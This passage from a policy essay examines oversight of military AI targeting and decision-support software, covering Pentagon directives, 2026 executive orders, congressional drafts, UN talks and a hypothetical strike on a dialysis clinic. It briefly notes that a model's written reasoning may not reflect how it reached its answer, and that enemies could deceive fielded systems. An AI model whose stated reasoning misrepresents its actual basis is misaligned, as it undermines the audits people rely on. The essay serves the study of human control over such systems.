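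The central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase the Pentagon has never clearly defined. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) summarised other requirements in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. A weapon must work as intended, stay within a limited area, allow people to stop it, and withstand enemy attempts to manipulate it. For most autonomous weapons, senior officials must also give approval before development begins and again before troops receive the weapon. The 2023 version added a full-page flowchart for these decisions, according to Breaking Defense.

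These rules all apply to weapon systems. The directive covers some advice, since a launcher that shows its crew possible targets counts as a "semi-autonomous" weapon and has to pass the tests. But Maven is a planning platform, separate from the aircraft that attacks the target. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that the directive therefore doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action. They attribute this gap to the flawed assumption that such software leaves human judgement intact.

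This directive may require some of the Pentagon's most senior officials to approve a missile that chooses between two lorries by itself, but it does not require their approval for a program that proposes 1,000 buildings as targets.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* suggests treating the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. That would bring target recommendation under the rules, but someone would have to decide where the chain begins, because a program that schedules fuel deliveries also contributes to a strike.

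On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. The order refers broadly to "AI systems", so the update could cover decision support, but the order does not require it to.

### The push for speed

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by statute. Kane and Chaudhry think many of the old barriers should be removed, but they object that the strategy directed the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of release and left guidance on how to do this safely for later. Six analysts would need about 30 days to check one new model on one task in one region, based on the earlier estimate of 1,900 hours.

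Trump's order to update the directive was part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay". It also cancelled a 2024 memorandum on the same subject and the accompanying guidance, which had set minimum safety practices for high-impact uses of AI.

Kane and Chaudhry write that the June memorandum also requires deployment within a month, but its text contains no such deadline. Their objection that it provides no money for making sure the systems are reliable is better supported. The memorandum does require the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to draw up standard testing methods within 120 days, and it holds commanders responsible for respecting civil liberties. But a model released in June could have been in use for three months before those methods were ready.

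### Congress

The waiver board cannot waive requirements that Congress writes into law, so legislation would protect testing rules much more firmly than a directive can. The defence act for fiscal 2026 already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing its AI models, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further on 10 June, when it approved its draft of the act for fiscal 2027. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a framework that would put the directive's review process into law. Systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses.

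Many of these clauses suit weapons better than planning tools. A stop button lets an operator call back a drone, but it does little for an officer with 300 buildings on her screen that are all plausible targets. The records would be more useful to her, and to anyone who later had to explain why she approved a particular building. The committee also wants a study of whether relying on AI erodes soldiers' essential skills, which matters because people can only check a recommendation if they still know how to do the work themselves.

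The draft prohibits using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon but not for choosing nuclear targets. Like the nuclear powers' pledges, it leaves AI advice before a launch largely unrestricted. Its testing provisions depend on an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two thirds.

The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, instructing it to update its policy and consider many of the same issues. A subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee combined a programme for reporting AI incidents with a framework for deploying models rapidly. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, while the Senate's had only cleared committee. Neither version had become law by early December.

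Gallego's letter is unusual because he asked directly about decision support. He asked how the new directive would prevent "targeting recommendations" from causing friendly fire, and which staff would deal with the risks to civilians. He also argued for caution on military grounds, because American forces depend on bases in allied countries and an enemy could trick a hastily fielded system into killing local people so that the host government would expel the Americans.

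Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reported. They were probably speaking at the hearing announced in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The commission, a House body, investigates and publicises abuses but can't send bills to a vote.

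### The United Nations and the campaign for a halt

No treaty deals specifically with decision support. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 79/239, which asked governments and other organisations for their views on military AI, and the ICRC replied with a submission in 2025. Resolution 80/58 then set up informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. Neither resolution binds armies, and informal exchanges can't adopt rules, though they can settle what later negotiations will cover.

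In its briefing for the Geneva meeting, Human Rights Watch criticised earlier international declarations for describing "responsibility" so generally that they may obscure duties states already have. Its proposed moratorium would cover any AI system used as the basis for targeting decisions. The British group Article 36 made a similar demand in March. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, call for a halt to AI target recommendations until new rules prevent such systems from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions.

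Guyot and Moyes also want people to have the right to keep their personal data out of targeting systems, and they want companies to help protect that right. Protection by companies is more practical, because a man in Gaza has no realistic way to assert the right against the Israeli army, while a phone company or an app developer can refuse to hand over location records.

The ICRC's milder restrictions would generally let an analyst consult a recommendation as long as people make the legal judgements themselves.

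### Four rules and one clinic

Suppose that on the tenth day of a war, a program recommends an attack on a two-storey building in a port town. It labels the building a drone workshop, with 91 per cent confidence. Small motors and tubing arrive there every week. A phone belonging to an engineer from the enemy's drone programme is in the building three times a week, for four hours each time. A satellite picture from 11 months ago shows drone crates in the yard.

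The workshop has since moved out and a dialysis clinic has moved in. The motors are for pumps, and the engineer has kidney failure.

| Rule | Objections it addresses | Main cost | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack mainly based on AI output | Human approval checks little; people become scores | Lost targets, especially those found at short notice | Inspectors judge whether the other evidence was sufficient |
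| Minimum verification standards | Errors at scale; human approval checks little | Reviewers, drone flights and some delay | Software blocks approval until the steps are done; inspectors sample files |
| Audit records | Lost responsibility; hidden abuse of power | Secure storage and people to read the records | Inspectors match records to strikes |
| Suspension after grave civilian harm | Errors at scale | Loss of a tool during a war | Logs show whether the tool was off; independent casualty counts show whether it should have been |

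**A ban on AI output as the main basis** would stop an officer from approving the strike mainly because of the 91 per cent score, so she would need other evidence that was strong enough by itself. But intelligence staff could have tracked the engineer's phone without AI, so an officer in a hurry could cite his visits and the crates without mentioning the program that led her to the building. An inspector could ask whether a competent analyst who had never seen the score would have approved the attack on the same evidence, but honest inspectors might well disagree.

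A complete moratorium would be clearer, though an army that combines all its intelligence on one platform would still argue about which functions it had to switch off. The ban's great advantage is that it also answers the ethical objection to killing someone because of a score, which the other three rules would permit if the score were accurate and the paperwork complete.

**Verification standards** might require a picture less than three days old, a second source independent of the first, and a half-hour review by someone who had not proposed the target. A new picture of the building would probably show ambulances and patients at the door. If it didn't, the reviewer would still have to find out what the building is now, which she can't learn from the old picture or the engineer's phone.

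If each review takes half an hour, reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would take 50 people working ten hours each. An air force that can hit that many targets in a day can find 50 reviewers, but it may not have enough drones and satellites to take the new pictures. The rule would also need an exception for a launcher that is about to fire.

Officers can satisfy a minimum review time by leaving a file open while they do something else. A written description of what the latest picture shows is harder to fake. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle, and a named person accountable for each engagement. An officer whose name is on the file would at least hesitate to invent a description.

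**Audit records** would not save the clinic, but they would show investigators the next morning that the engineer's visits had contributed most to the score, that the picture was 11 months old and that the approving officer had opened the file for 40 seconds. Investigators could then search for other buildings the program had flagged because a sick person kept going there. If the army also recorded what each target turned out to be, it could calculate the program's precision.

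Rosen and Anderson-Samways also propose keeping the model's written reasoning. This may help investigators, but it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, so the records should also include the original evidence and every action the officer took. Someone outside the chain of command must be able to read these records.

**Suspension after grave civilian harm** resembles how aviation regulators ground a type of aircraft after crashes. The clinic's patients would already be dead, but the army would have to stop using the program on similar buildings until it understood the mistake. If the program had confused patients with workers, this could save people in dozens of other clinics. Human Rights Watch argues, with good reason, that withdrawing a fielded system is not a sufficient safeguard, because an attacker needs to know how it behaves before using it on real people.

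The rule also gives an army a reason not to count the dead, since harm that nobody confirms can't trigger a suspension. Credible outside evidence, such as a list of named victims from Airwars, should be enough to trigger one. The enemy could also abuse the rule by faking an atrocity or deceiving the program, as Gallego fears. If the suspension were short and limited to one function, the enemy would gain less and the rest of the platform would keep running.

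Verification standards and audit records are the best combination, because the standards could save the clinic and the records would show whether officers had followed them. A ban is worth adding for strikes on individuals at home, where the objection to scoring is strongest and an army can usually wait. None of the four rules does much to prevent escalation, because they govern attacks on particular targets, and a model's advice can push a president towards war without proposing a target.

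### The case against new rules

The June memorandum accuses America's competitors of using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". If that is true, a country that limits itself could lose to one that doesn't, and the winner's methods would spread anyway. Governments also can't easily verify each other's restraint, because a foreign inspector would have to read secret target files to know how carefully anyone had checked them.

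Rival states may still make promises about military AI. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted this agreement among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia in November. But an officer who approves a target's name after 20 seconds is also involved in the decision, so a promise worded this way would forbid very little.

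The argument from competition is strongest against a general ban, which would mean missing some real targets. It is much weaker against audit records, which don't delay strikes, and against checks on buildings that will still be there tomorrow. Hitting a dialysis clinic also doesn't help an army defeat a rival. Accepting some unequal limits would not be new, because the law of war already binds an army whose enemy ignores it.

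Another objection to special rules for AI is that existing law already covers every attack, whether a program, a spy or a colonel suggested it. On this view, special rules would add nothing useful and might lead officers to follow a checklist and stop thinking. Detailed rules can also become outdated within a year or two as the software changes.

The premise is correct, and Human Rights Watch also relies on it when it argues that an army can't create its own time pressure and then use it as an excuse for skipping precautions. But a tired officer can't tell from the duty to do everything feasible whether an 11-month-old photograph is good enough. Armies already turn general law into specific orders, such as the 2003 American rule on strikes expected to kill more than 30 civilians, and a rule on the age of photographs would be another such order.

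The most serious objection is that delay also kills people. The White House expects AI to protect American troops and make strikes more precise, and faster warnings reportedly saved aircraft over Iran. Minab partly supports this objection, because someone might have seen the analyst's note about the site if the Pentagon had replaced its old targeting database on time.

The harm done by delaying new software for a test depends on whether the software is better than what it replaces, which nobody knows without testing it. Suppose an army attacks 340 targets a day and 1 per cent of them are mistakes. If a new program would cut that rate to 0.6 per cent, delaying it for a 30-day test in wartime would lead to about 41 extra wrongful strikes. If the program would instead raise the rate to 1.4 per cent, skipping the test would lead to about 41 extra wrongful strikes every month until somebody noticed.

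Armies can avoid most of this dilemma by testing in peacetime, when a month's delay usually causes no deaths. They can also introduce some programs sooner than others. A program that warns pilots about missiles or flags outdated records for analysts can go into service early, because its false alarms mostly waste time. Programs that add names and buildings to a target list should not be used until their test results are in.
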